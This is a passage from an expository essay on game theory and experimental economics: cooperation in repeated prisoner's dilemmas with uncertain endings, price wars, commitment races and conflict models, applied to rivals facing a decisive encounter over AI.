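| 32 | 50% | Never pays | 34% | 10% |
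| 40 | 50% | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 50% | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 75% | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 75% | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 75% | 16% | 57% | 85% |

When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in games that began in the first ten rounds of a session to about 6% in games that began after 110 rounds. When it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it also fell, from 31% to 22%. It rose only when it was risk dominant, from 47% to 71%.

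The confidence needed also predicted behaviour better than how far δ exceeded the minimum for cooperation. With 48 points and a 50% chance of another round, δ was 0.42 above that minimum. With 40 points and a 75% chance, it was 0.35 above, yet students cooperated much more.

Even so, risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, students cooperated less in their last game than in their first. Only the most favourable conditions, with 48 points and a 75% chance of another round, produced high cooperation in every session.

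One reason is that risk dominance assumes players think their partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, while real expectations vary and change with experience. Students were more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. A few early defectors could therefore gradually lead a group to stop cooperating.

This can't be the whole explanation. With 48 points and a 50% chance of another round, 57% of students cooperated at the start of their first game, well above the 38% needed for cooperating to be the better choice on average, assuming those students were following something like grim trigger. Cooperation still declined, perhaps because students gave too much weight to the many games that ended after one round, where defecting always earned more.

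### Results from 15 papers

The 2016 survey, published in final form in 2018, pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers. About two-thirds of the choices come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but they report that the main results hold without them.

By the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 49% where it could, and 56% where it was also risk dominant. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in single encounters. High rates appeared only where players needed very little confidence in each other. For example, cooperation was risk dominant in two games with a δ of 0.875, but 86% of participants cooperated in the one that required about 5% confidence, compared with about a third in the one that required 35%.

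The pooled data also help explain why the 1978 and 1983 experiments found so little effect. Participants played only one game under each set of conditions, and the effect seems to grow with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, with the 1978 payoffs, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first game and 61 points in their fifteenth.

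### Mistakes that remain without any doubt about the opponent

In the 2024 version of *Facing the Grim Truth*, by Duffy and colleagues, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games against a computer that used the grim trigger strategy. Participants had to pass a quiz on how the computer worked, and the screen showed its next move before they chose their own. If doubt about the other player were the only obstacle to cooperation, they should have played almost perfectly.

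The right policy was to cooperate in every round if the chance of another round was above 50%, and to defect in every round otherwise. Hardly anyone followed it throughout. In the 2026 version, which covers a second group of students, Duffy and colleagues report that only 3% to 8% of participants made the right choice at least 95% of the time.

Some of the mistakes were failures to cooperate. When the chance of another round was 70%, about a quarter of participants defected in the first round. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the survey's estimates that 37% of experienced players would defect against human opponents at the same probability. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that doubt about the opponent explains only part of the failure to cooperate.

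Participants also cooperated when they had no reason to. They often did so in the first round when the chance of another round was only 33% or 40%. More than half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, although they knew that the computer would never cooperate again. This became less common with practice.

Students sometimes gambled on when a game would end, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing". They did this in 10% of their first twelve games and 14% of their last twelve. Some participants may have believed that the chance of stopping rose as a game approached its expected length. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, like believing a coin is due to land on heads after several tails.

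Luck may have encouraged the habit, because anyone who happened to defect in the last round collected the extra points and escaped punishment. About one in six participants did not follow the right policy but earned at least as much as it would have earned them.

This belief harms only the person who holds it when the opponent is a computer. It could do more damage between two people, because each might expect the other to defect as the game goes on and try to defect first.

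### How the length of past games changes behaviour

Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, found that the length of earlier games has a large effect on behaviour, even though it contains no information about the length of the next game when the chance of stopping is known and constant. They used 103 sessions from the survey's data and looked at the first third of the games in each session. In some sessions, more than two-thirds of these early games happened to last at least as long as the median length implied by the odds. In the later games of those sessions, people cooperated in 46% of first rounds, compared with 32% in other sessions.

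The length of early games affected cooperation at least as much as the length of more recent ones, and the effect faded slowly if at all. Mengel and colleagues also checked whether the sessions with long games were more cooperative to begin with. They probably weren't, because the length of the last third of games was not related to cooperation in the first third.

They also estimated a model in which people judge each strategy by how much it would have earned in past games. In the version that fitted the data best, people gave 43% of the weight to the actual length of those games and the rest to their expected length. Chance differences in game length therefore seem to have affected what people learned, even though they knew the odds of a game continuing.

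Bigoni and colleagues found that a random ending reduced cooperation in games averaging 20 seconds, but most of their early games with random endings happened to be short, which affects this finding. Mengel and colleagues repeated the experiment with different sets of game lengths.

| Type of game | Average time spent cooperating |
|---|---|
| Exactly 20 seconds | 54% |
| Random, same lengths as the original experiment | 40% |
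| Random, with short games replaced by long ones and vice versa | 51% |
| Random, with lengths drawn separately for each pair | 47% |

Only the original lengths produced a statistically significant difference from the fixed games. With separate draws, people were still significantly less likely to cooperate at the start of a game, so the original finding was probably not just luck. But a random ending seems to reduce cooperation less than it first appeared to.

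People outside a laboratory rarely know the odds of meeting again, so they have better reason than laboratory subjects to learn from how long their past relationships lasted. Two rivals could face the same odds and still behave differently because one of them is used to relationships that end abruptly.

### How much cooperation comes from other motives

Some people may cooperate because they care about the other player or want to return a favour. Reuben and Suetens (2011) separated these motives from self-interest by letting players choose one action if the current round was the last and another if it was not. Players cooperated more when the game was going to continue. Very few cooperated in a last round, even when they knew that the other player was cooperating. Reuben and Suetens conclude that the most common motive for cooperation in repeated games is strategic.

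Dal Bó and Fréchette reach a similar conclusion in their survey, finding no robust evidence that altruism affects cooperation when self-interested players could sustain it anyway. However, most of the evidence comes from correlating people's generosity with how they play. Generous people may defect if they expect others to, and selfish people may cooperate for gain, so the two can behave alike in a mixed group.

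To get around this, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, sorted 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn by whether they said they would cooperate in a single encounter if the other player did. The 44% who would counted as prosocial and the rest as selfish. Most of the students then played 20 indefinite games in a prosocial, selfish or mixed group, and in the main experiments they knew which kind of group they were in.

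With the payoffs Kölle and colleagues used, self-interested players could sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round was at least 67%. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round.

| Chance of another round | Selfish groups | Mixed groups | Prosocial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 35% | 72% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 85% |

Telling students about their group made little difference. When Kölle and colleagues formed the groups without announcing it, and the chance of another round was 60%, selfish groups cooperated 22% of the time and prosocial groups 68%. The two types of student did not differ in intelligence or attitude to risk. Some of the gap might still reflect optimism, since people who would return a favour may expect others to do the same.

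In mixed groups, which are closest to ordinary experiments, 35% of students cooperated at the lower probability of another round. This shows roughly how much cooperation comes from motives other than self-interest. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those students were making mistakes, and cooperation fell to 29% in the last ten games. Raising the probability to 80% nearly doubled the overall rate, so the prospect of future gains explains much of the cooperation at that level.

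How much other motives matter depends heavily on who plays with whom. With an 80% chance of another round, selfish groups cooperated less than half as often as prosocial ones, although the future was long enough to sustain cooperation in both. By the formula above, 80% is also the exact threshold at which cooperation becomes risk dominant for self-interested players with these payoffs, so they needed to be at least 50% confident that the other player would cooperate. The prosocial students' willingness to cooperate was mostly conditional, too. In the initial single encounter, only 7% of all students were willing to cooperate with someone who defected.

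## A decisive encounter of unknown date: stakes and warning

In most of the experiments so far, every round had the same stakes, but a decisive encounter over AI could matter more than all the dealings before it. A small extension of the prisoner's dilemma helps show when not knowing the date of such an encounter would restrain the rivals. The model is only an illustration with arbitrary numbers, and does not come from the published literature.

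Two rivals play repeatedly for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each round has a probability *q* = 10% of being decisive. A decisive round multiplies every payoff by *M* = 100 and ends the relationship, while play always continues after an ordinary round. On average, nine ordinary rounds precede the decisive one. In the decisive round, each player earns 300 if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 500 and the cooperator gets 0.

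### If both rivals recognise the decisive round

A player who realises that the round is decisive gains 200 points by defecting on a cooperator and has no later rounds to lose. Defecting is also better by 100 points if the other player defects. Both therefore defect, even though neither could have predicted the date.

The size of the stakes doesn't affect this choice either. The players would also defect if *M* were 1, because they would still know the round is the last. Higher stakes only increase what the players lose by failing to cooperate.

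Cooperation can survive in the ordinary rounds. Defecting in one gains a player 2 points but puts cooperation in the later ordinary rounds at risk. There are nine of these on average, each worth 2 points more with cooperation than without, so the expected loss is 18 points. The decisive round does not affect this comparison, because each player will get 100 points in it whatever happens before.

The rivals could therefore build a long and sincere record of restraint that gives neither of them any information about the decisive round. If both cooperated in every round, each would earn an average of 218 more points than if both always defected, and only 18 of those points would come from ordinary rounds.

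### If neither can recognise it

Now suppose that a decisive round looks like any other until it is over. Each player has to choose on the basis of a round's average stakes, which are

*E* = (1 − *q*) + *qM* = 0.9 + 10 = 10.9

times the ordinary ones. Defecting against grim trigger gains 2*E* now, or 21.8 points, and loses 2*E* in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is (1 − *q*)/*q*, or nine, so the expected loss is 196.2 points. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

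2*E* × (1 − *q*)/*q* ≥ 2*E*.

The stakes cancel, leaving *q* ≤ 1/2 for any *M*. Raising *M* makes defection more tempting, but it also makes the future more valuable in the same proportion, because the decisive encounter probably still lies ahead.

This is the most favourable case for an unknown date, but doubt about the other player still matters, as it does in any game with a constant chance of ending. Cooperation is risk dominant only if *q* is at most 40%. If a lone cooperator loses 15 points instead of getting 0, and so loses 1,500 in the decisive round, the limit falls to 10%.

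The players' ignorance is also hard to preserve. Both do better if neither can recognise the decisive round, but a player who secretly learned to do so would gain 200 points.

### If only one of them can recognise it

Suppose that Ann will recognise the decisive round, Bob won't, and both know this. If Bob cooperates throughout, he earns 27 points on average from ordinary rounds and then nothing in the decisive one, where Ann defects. If both always defect, he earns 9 points and then 100. He therefore has no reason to cooperate even in ordinary rounds, so Ann's advantage deprives them both of the benefits of cooperation.

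However, Bob can still have reason to cooperate when he is unsure whether Ann can recognise the decisive round. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she can, defecting gains him 16.8 points now but loses him 61.2 later on average. He has reason to cooperate until he puts that chance above about 67%. This helps preserve ordinary cooperation, but if Ann can recognise the decisive round, she takes 500 points and he gets nothing.

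### If there are warning signs

Rivals may also suspect that a round is decisive without being sure. If both believe it is decisive with probability *p*, the average gain from defecting is 2 × (1 + 99*p*). With probability 1 − *p*, the round is ordinary and the game goes on, so the defector loses the benefits of later cooperation.

Those benefits depend on what the players will know later. If they will recognise the decisive round when it comes, only cooperation in ordinary rounds is at risk, which is worth 18 points. Restraint now requires

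2 × (1 + 99*p*) ≤ 18 × (1 − *p*), or *p* ≤ 7.4%.

If they will never recognise it, cooperation in the decisive round is at risk too, and the future is worth 218 points. The condition becomes

2 × (1 + 99*p*) ≤ 218 × (1 − *p*), or *p* ≤ 52%.

| Suspicion that this round is decisive | Average gain from defecting | Expected loss if they will recognise later decisive rounds | Expected loss if they won't |
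|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 17.8 | 215.8 |
| 5% | 11.9 | 17.1 | 207.1 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 16.2 | 196.2 |
| 25% | 51.5 | 13.5 | 163.5 |
| 50% | 101.0 | 9.0 | 109.0 |
| 60% | 120.8 | 7.2 | 87.2 |

Without a warning, the players' suspicion would equal *q*, or 10%. This is above the lower limit of 7.4%, so rivals who cannot judge the present round but expect to recognise any later decisive one will defect now. If *M* were 1,000, the lower limit would fall to 0.8%, while the upper limit would still be just above 50%.

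Whether restraint survives a warning can also depend on what the players expect of each other. Suppose a warning appears before every decisive round, but also before one ordinary round in nine. Since ordinary rounds are nine times as common as decisive ones, half of all warnings are false. If both players expect restraint during warnings, defecting gains 101 points and loses 109 on average, so restraint is an equilibrium. But if each expects the other to defect whenever a warning appears, both will, and they will cooperate only when there is no warning.

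More accurate warnings could make things worse. If the sign appeared before only one ordinary round in twelve, players who saw it would put the chance that the coming round was decisive at 57%, and they could no longer sustain mutual restraint during warnings.

### If the relationship continues afterwards

A decisive round might leave the relationship intact, with only ordinary rounds after it. Let δ be the chance of another round each time. Defecting in the decisive round gains 200 points and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint requires

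2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 200, or δ ≥ 100/101 ≈ 0.99.

The players would have to expect about 100 further rounds. If they met once a month, that would take more than eight years, and any impatience would raise the number required. For other stakes, the threshold is *M*/(*M* + 1).

Restraint is easier if more encounters of the same size may follow. If every later round has a 10% chance of hundredfold stakes, and players would also show restraint in those rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.90. Both figures assume that the loser can still punish the winner. That may be false if victory brings lasting power.

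### Price wars during booms

The same conflict between a large temptation today and an average future appears in price-fixing. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models a few firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement, because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. Demand varies from period to period, and all the firms observe it before setting prices.

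The working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), explains why booms are dangerous for such firms. A firm gains more from undercutting its rivals when demand is high. But its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depend on average demand and so are the same whether or not there is a boom today.

For example, suppose two identical firms each earn 10 in a normal year by charging the monopoly price. One year in ten is a boom with ten times as many customers, when each firm would earn 100 at that price. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and doubles its profit for that year, but earns nothing afterwards. If each year counts for 75% of the one before, future profits are worth at most 3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) = 57. That is enough to deter a price cut that gains 10 in a normal year, but not one that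 gains 100 in a boom.

If the firms had to set prices before they knew whether there would be a boom, undercutting would gain only 19 on average, and they could charge the monopoly price every year. In this example, a decisive round undermines cooperation only when players recognise it before they act.

Rotemberg and Saloner's firms can lower their prices during a boom until undercutting is no longer worthwhile, an option that players in a prisoner's dilemma lack. In the example, each firm could still earn about 39 in a boom year. If the firms could only collude fully or compete fully, they would compete in booms. That would make the future less valuable, so they might have to compete in some milder booms as well.

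Rivals who can choose how much to cooperate could use the same method in a decisive encounter that leaves the relationship intact. In the earlier game where each player chooses a level of cooperation *a*, the ideal level was 0.5. If δ is 0.9, a future of full cooperation in ordinary rounds is worth 2.25 points. Defecting in a round with hundredfold stakes gains 100*a*², so the players can sustain a level of up to 0.15. Each would then get 12.75 points out of a possible 25, about half the benefit of full cooperation, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would get none. A rival facing a decisive encounter may therefore do better to ask for a modest concession than for complete restraint.

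Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in American railroads in the 1880s, car manufacturing in the 1950s and the price of cement. The price of cement tended to fall relative to other prices when the economy was strong, which was surprising because an economist had used the industry as an example of cartels that break down in recessions.

Later evidence from real markets is weaker. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, notes that a later study of the railroad data found better support for a rival theory, in which unusually low demand sets off price wars. Rotemberg and Saloner also assume that a boom today does not affect demand tomorrow. Other economists have since shown that the prediction can reverse if demand follows certain other patterns.

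Rojas tested the theory in a laboratory, using prisoner's dilemmas with low, medium or high demand. High demand came up 20% of the time, and players knew the level before each choice. The payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium at low and medium demand but not at high demand. In the published version, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (2012), Rojas reports that cooperation fell dramatically when players expected unusually high demand and returned to high levels otherwise. At a Federal Trade Commission conference, Harrington called the support for the theory solid. He noted that the gap in cooperation between high demand and the other levels shrank when the payoffs made cooperation at high demand easier.

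The working paper gives less reason to expect cooperation to recover, because permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. In theory, rivals who expect a breakdown when stakes peak can treat it as an exception and cooperate again afterwards, but some may see it as a betrayal.

### Seeing how much the future counts

Baye and Jansen (1996) examined a model in which the stakes stay the same but the weight that players put on the next round varies at random. Barlo and Ürgün (2011), in *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, report that the result depends on when the players learn the current weight. The folk theorem holds if they act before they see it, but if they see it first, they can't sustain the most efficient outcomes.

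Suppose that nine rounds in ten are safe, with a 95% chance of another round, and the rest are dangerous, with only a 10% chance. Players who choose before they know which kind of round they are in face an average chance of 86.5%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains them 2 points now and loses them about 12.8 later, so they can cooperate in every round. If they know the kind of round before they choose, defecting in a dangerous round still gains 2 points but loses at most 1.5, so they defect. They can still cooperate in safe rounds, but they earn less than they would by cooperating in every round.

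If players recognise the decisive round when it arrives, they face both this problem and the one that Rotemberg and Saloner describe, because the gain from defecting is highest just when there is no future cooperation left to lose.

Barlo and Ürgün extend the model by letting conditions depend on the past, so the chance of another round can drift downwards over a long period. They assume it can come arbitrarily close to zero. The folk theorem still holds when players judge the relationship from its beginning. But in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts long enough, every equilibrium is practically certain to include long runs of mutual defection. An agreement that looks sound when rivals make it may therefore later fail for a while, even if nobody has broken it.

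### A last encounter that can reward and punish

A known final round doesn't always destroy cooperation. Benoît and Krishna treat a repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game", which can take any form. If the end-game has several equilibria, players can use it to reward and punish earlier conduct, as in the late rounds of the declining games described above. One equilibrium serves as the normal ending, and for each player, another leaves that player worse off by at least some fixed amount. Because each ending is an equilibrium, nobody has to act against their own interests to carry out the punishment.

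Benoît and Krishna prove that if this threat is large enough, patient players in a sufficiently long game can come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows. The required threat doesn't grow with the length of the game, because it only has to prevent unravelling in the last few ordinary rounds. In earlier rounds, the players can punish each other within the repeated game.

If the decisive encounter is a prisoner's dilemma, it has only one equilibrium, so it provides no threat. A version of Chicken, shown here with the row player's payoff first, does provide a threat.

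| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 300, 300 | 100, 500 |
| Stand firm | 500, 100 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium the first player yields, and in another the second does. Suppose the rivals know that they will play exactly ten ordinary prisoner's dilemmas and then this game. They could agree to cooperate in all ten rounds and then decide who yields by a coin toss, which is worth 300 points to each on average. If one defects in an ordinary round, that player has to yield and gets only 100. Defecting gains 2 points and loses at least 200, so both cooperate in all ten rounds, even though they know exactly when the decisive encounter will come.

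The payoffs in the decisive encounter can therefore matter more than uncertainty about its date. If mutual aggression is worse for each side than giving way, as in a war that would ruin both, past conduct can decide who gives way. It has no influence when giving way is the worst outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The theorem shows that such an arrangement is possible, but the players also have to expect it. They need a shared record of who broke the rules, and each has a reason to dispute it, because a player whose rival is at fault gets 500 points instead of an average of 300. If each arrives believing the other should yield, both stand firm and get nothing.

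### Would each side rather commit first?

Commitment races are a more serious objection. A player could commit to standing firm before the encounter, for instance by handing control to a system that cannot back down. Once the rival sees this, its best reply is to yield, however badly the first player has behaved. The threat of losing later cooperation in ordinary rounds is far too weak to deter the first player. With a 10% chance of the decisive encounter in each round, that cooperation is worth 18 points, while committing successfully gains 200.

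Whether the objection succeeds depends on how dangerous the race is. If both players wait, they toss the coin and expect 300 points each. If only one races to commit, the racer gets 500 and the other gets 100. If both race, let *c* be the chance that both commit before either sees what the other has done, which leaves them with nothing. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Each then expects

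300 × (1 − *c*).

If *c* is 50%, this comes to 150 points. Racing is then better whatever the other player does, since it earns 500 instead of 300 against a player who waits, and 150 instead of 100 against one who races. The race has turned Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma with a single equilibrium, and past conduct can no longer affect the outcome.

If *c* is above two-thirds, a player whose rival is racing does better by waiting. The race is then another game of Chicken, with one equilibrium in which the first player waits and another in which the second does. Past conduct can again determine which player waits.

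The objection is therefore right if one player can usually commit visibly before the other. It is weaker if commitments are slow to detect and both sides know they are likely to commit simultaneously. But the risk of simultaneous commitment is an unreliable restraint, because a player who overestimates its own speed will race anyway. An unknown date doesn't remove the temptation either, since players who fear that the encounter may come at any time have a reason to commit immediately, before there is any conduct to reward or punish.

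### What people do when they know a round is the last

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, tested how people behave in a last round that they can recognise when it comes but can't predict. At Tilburg University, 180 people played in fixed pairs, with a 60% chance of another round after each one. One player in each pair moved first, and the other could respond to that move. In the main version, both players chose separately for last and continuing rounds, as described earlier.

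Players cooperated in 48% of their choices for continuing rounds and 15% of their choices for last rounds. The gap was already there in the first round, before anyone had seen how their partner behaved. In 33% of their choices, second movers returned cooperation only if the game would continue, and in 6% they returned it either way.

Reuben and Suetens also attributed about 19 points of the 33-point fall to first movers who expected the other player to defect, and about 14 to second movers who had been cooperating only for future benefit. The players knew to expect little restraint in a last round.

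In two other versions, players learned before choosing whether the round was the last, which is closer to recognising a decisive encounter when it arrives. Cooperation was 39% in continuing rounds and 25% in last rounds in one version, and 42% and 20% in the other. Cooperation fell in all three versions despite the random date.

These players probably had less reason to cooperate than those in the model. Reuben and Suetens deliberately set the chance of another round just below the 61% threshold for cooperation. As in the earlier experiments, the last round also carried no higher stakes than the others.

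### When the payoffs change during the game

In *Cooperation in stochastic games* (Kloosterman, 2019), the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma could change during play, so players had to consider which payoffs they would face later. *Human Behavior patterns in the Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chalioti and Hunmna, 2025) describes a simple game of this kind. After the first round, one of two sets of payoffs is chosen at random and applies for the rest of the game. Defecting on a cooperator gains 20 points with either set, but mutual cooperation earns 62 points with the good set and only 32 with the bad one. Mutual defection earns 24 with either.

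If the chance of another round is 60%, lasting cooperation is possible with the good set but not with the bad one. Players can therefore cooperate in the opening round only if the good set has at least a 35% chance of coming up. If the bad set comes up, they should start to defect.

Kloosterman found that, with enough experience, people cooperated more when the future they expected gave them a reason to. But they often kept cooperating after the payoffs had changed and cooperation could no longer be part of an equilibrium. Their behaviour depended more on what the other player had done than the theory predicts.

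This suggests that a habit of cooperation can outlast the incentives that created it, which might help rivals who suddenly face a decisive encounter. The evidence from Rojas suggests otherwise, since cooperation there fell sharply when the temptation rose. In a game like the one Chalioti and Hunmna describe, players who keep cooperating out of habit give up the same 20 points as before, but in a decisive encounter they would suddenly give up much more.

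## When winning brings lasting power, a longer future can increase conflict

A longer expected future makes cooperation easier when the victim of an attack can still punish the attacker later, because players have more to lose from punishment. But if the winner of a fight keeps an advantage in every later round, a longer future also makes winning more valuable, and rivals who would otherwise have settled may fight.

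### When fighting becomes worthwhile

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, describe two rivals who compete for a prize worth 100 points in every round. Neither can trust the other to disarm, so each spends 30 points a round on arms. If they split the prize, each is left with 20 points.

Either rival can start a fight instead, which destroys 30 points of that round's prize. Each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the remaining 70 points, then gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms. The loser gets nothing in that round or any later one.

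In the first round, a fight earns each rival 5 points on average, which is half of 70 minus the 30 spent on arms. In every later round, it is worth an average of 50. Compared with settling, fighting therefore loses 15 points now and gains 30 in each later round, so it pays if

30δ/(1 − δ) > 15, or δ > 1/3.

| Continuation probability | Average total from settling | Average total from fighting |
|---|---|---|
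| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

An uncertain ending does nothing to restrain these rivals. Fighting in the first round earns 55 points on average and settling in every round earns 40, whether they know that the game has exactly two rounds or play a coin-toss game that lasts two on average. A known last round is the safest, because a winner would have no later rounds in which to benefit.

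### Why the cost of peace matters

Fighting is worthwhile in the example because it ends the need for arms, which use up 60 of the two rivals' points in every round of peace, while the fight destroys 30 points only once. Lasting power alone wouldn't produce this result, because an even chance of getting the whole prize is worth the same on average as a certain half. If the rivals could split the prize without arming, each would get 50 points a round and would lose 15 points on average by starting a fight, whatever the value of δ.

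In general, if the two sides spend *A* points a round on arms and a fight destroys *D* points, fighting pays when

δ > *D*/(*A* + *D*).

The rivals would do best if both disarmed, but the usual threats of punishment can't enforce an agreement to do so, because a player who secretly keeps its weapons could eliminate the other, leaving nobody to punish it.

Compensation doesn't solve the problem either. When δ is 0.5, rivals can expect 80 points between them if they settle and 110 if they fight, so no division of the 80 points would make both prefer peace.

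### Arms as an investment

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had already questioned the usual view that long relationships encourage cooperation. In their two-period model, each side divides its resources between production and arms, and the side with more arms gets a larger share of what they produce. A larger share in the first period also means more resources in the second, so arms are partly an investment. Skaperdas and Syropoulos show that the sides waste more on arms when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, when they start with more, and when conflict is more effective.

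However, the sides in that model can't choose between fighting and settling. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) examines that choice over a limited number of periods. Both sides would do better in the short run by settling, but an advantage gained over a rival today compounds in later periods, so each side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent lead. War can therefore break out between rational rivals who understand each other's position perfectly.

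A longer future can also lead rivals to spend more on arms even when they stay at peace. McBride and Skaperdas extend their model to let the rivals choose how much to spend on arms. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, the example's other numbers imply that each side spends 17.5 points when δ is 0, 42.5 when it is 0.5 and 92.5 when it is 0.75. In the last case, rivals at peace would together spend nearly twice the value of the prize in every round.

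### What students did

McBride and Skaperdas tested the original example, with arms fixed at 30 points, on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used the same three continuation probabilities as Dal Bó, who had found that cooperation rose with the chance of another round.

The students played 12 or 24 games each and knew the continuation probability in advance. At the start of each game, each player chose "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, they settled for the whole game. If either chose to flip, they fought and the computer picked the winner at random.

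| Continuation probability | Students who chose to fight | Games that ended in settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

Settlements were much rarer than choices to settle, because one student could start a fight alone. Students fought more when the probability was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was 0, and both differences were highly significant. The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was not, even though the average gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. The loser of a fight lost 30 points, so some students may have chosen to settle because they disliked risk.

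The experiment is good evidence that people will gamble on a lasting victory when a longer future makes it worthwhile, but weaker evidence about how real conflicts start. Both students always had the same average payoff, so when δ was 0.5 or 0.75, fighting was the better choice for both. They also couldn't negotiate, disarm or decide how much to spend on arms.

### When one side is about to become stronger

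A longer future can also lead to war if the balance of power is about to change, even when no one pays for arms. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 points to divide each round. Ann proposes a division, and Bob either accepts it or fights. If they fight, each loses 20 points once, and the winner gets all 100 points a round from then on. Bob has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance from the next round onwards.

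If δ is 0.5, a fight now is worth 80 points to Bob. Ann can offer him that much from the current round alone, so they settle.

If δ is 0.9, a fight now is worth 480 points to him. If he waits, Ann will later offer him only what he could expect from fighting in his weaker position, which is worth 162 points today. Even if she gave him all 100 points in the current round, he would have only 262, so he fights. Ann could promise him more in later rounds, but she would have no reason to keep that promise once she was stronger.

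Compensation would prevent the fight if Ann could pay it immediately. She could borrow 318 points, give them to Bob, and still expect 520 points from peace, compared with 480 from a fight. Unlike the rivals who pay for arms, Ann and Bob have more to share if they stay at peace. They fight only because she can't pay him enough before the balance of power changes.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested a model of this kind that James Fearon had proposed in 1995. When bargaining power was going to shift, a higher chance that the interaction would continue made costly bargaining breakdowns more common, especially after participants had gained experience.

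### If the loser can recover or the damage is greater

McBride and Skaperdas's example assumes that one defeat eliminates a rival permanently. The table shows how high δ must be for fighting to be worthwhile if the loser may instead recover, which would return both sides to their original positions.

| How long the winner's advantage lasts | Fight destroys 30 points | Fight destroys 80 points |
|---|---|---|
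| Permanently | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 50% chance of ending after each round | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One round | 0.50 | Never pays |

The prospect that the loser will recover can remove the reason to fight when fighting destroys a lot. It makes only a modest difference when fighting destroys little, because one round of dominance is worth twice the loss from fighting. A loser who recovers could also punish the winner, which might make an agreement to disarm easier to enforce.

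McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, reach similar conclusions even when no single battle is decisive and a side drops out only after losing a series of smaller conflicts.

Lasting damage deters fighting much more than one-time damage does. If a fight destroyed the entire current prize but left later ones intact, a permanent victory would still be worth fighting for whenever δ was above about 0.63. But if the fight permanently reduced the prize to less than 40 points a round, an even chance of winning would be worth less than the 20 points a round that each side gets from armed peace, so fighting would be the worse choice however long the future.

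Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, question the assumption that a fight does the same damage however heavily the sides are armed. They show that cooperation is more likely if more arms make a fight more destructive. Since a longer future can encourage rivals to arm, in that case it might also make them more afraid of war.

### If the rivals can trade

Hausken (2008), in *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future*, replies to Skaperdas and Syropoulos by adding trade. Each side produces a different good but wants both, and can get the other's by trading or raiding. As the future becomes more important, the sides raid less in the first period relative to the second.

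Trade may not be the only reason for this reversal. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos's model, a side's future resources depend on how much it gets in the first period, including through conflict. In Hausken's main model, they depend on how much it produces, so effort spent on raiding in the first period leaves it with fewer resources later. Hausken reports qualitatively similar results when future resources depend on first-period consumption instead, which suggests this difference does not fully explain the reversal. But the effect of a longer future does depend on whether rivals gain strength through production or by taking resources from each other.

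### Holding out for better terms

A long future can also delay cooperation between rivals who don't intend to fight. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states usually have to agree on the terms of a treaty before they can enforce it. Enforcement resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it is easier when states care more about the future. But states that care more about the future also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will affect them for a long time.

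In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Suppose each state gains 6 points a year from the deal it prefers and 5 from the other. Until one gives in, both get nothing.

If the states discount the future by 10% a year, the extra point a year from the better deal is worth 10 points today. Each state loses 5 points a year while it holds out. In an equilibrium with delay, each state must be indifferent between holding out and giving in, which requires the other to give in at a rate of 0.5 a year. If both give in at that rate, agreement takes one year on average. If they discount the future by 1% a year, the better deal is worth an extra 100 points. The rate then falls to 0.05, and the average delay rises to ten years.

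These are the longest delays the model allows. In other equilibria, one side may give in immediately. The model also allows only two deals, which Fearon considers probably its most restrictive assumption. If states can propose compromises and know each other's position, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. When they don't know each other's position, the theoretical prediction is unclear. A state may then delay to show that it can wait, and more patient states may have to delay longer to prove it.

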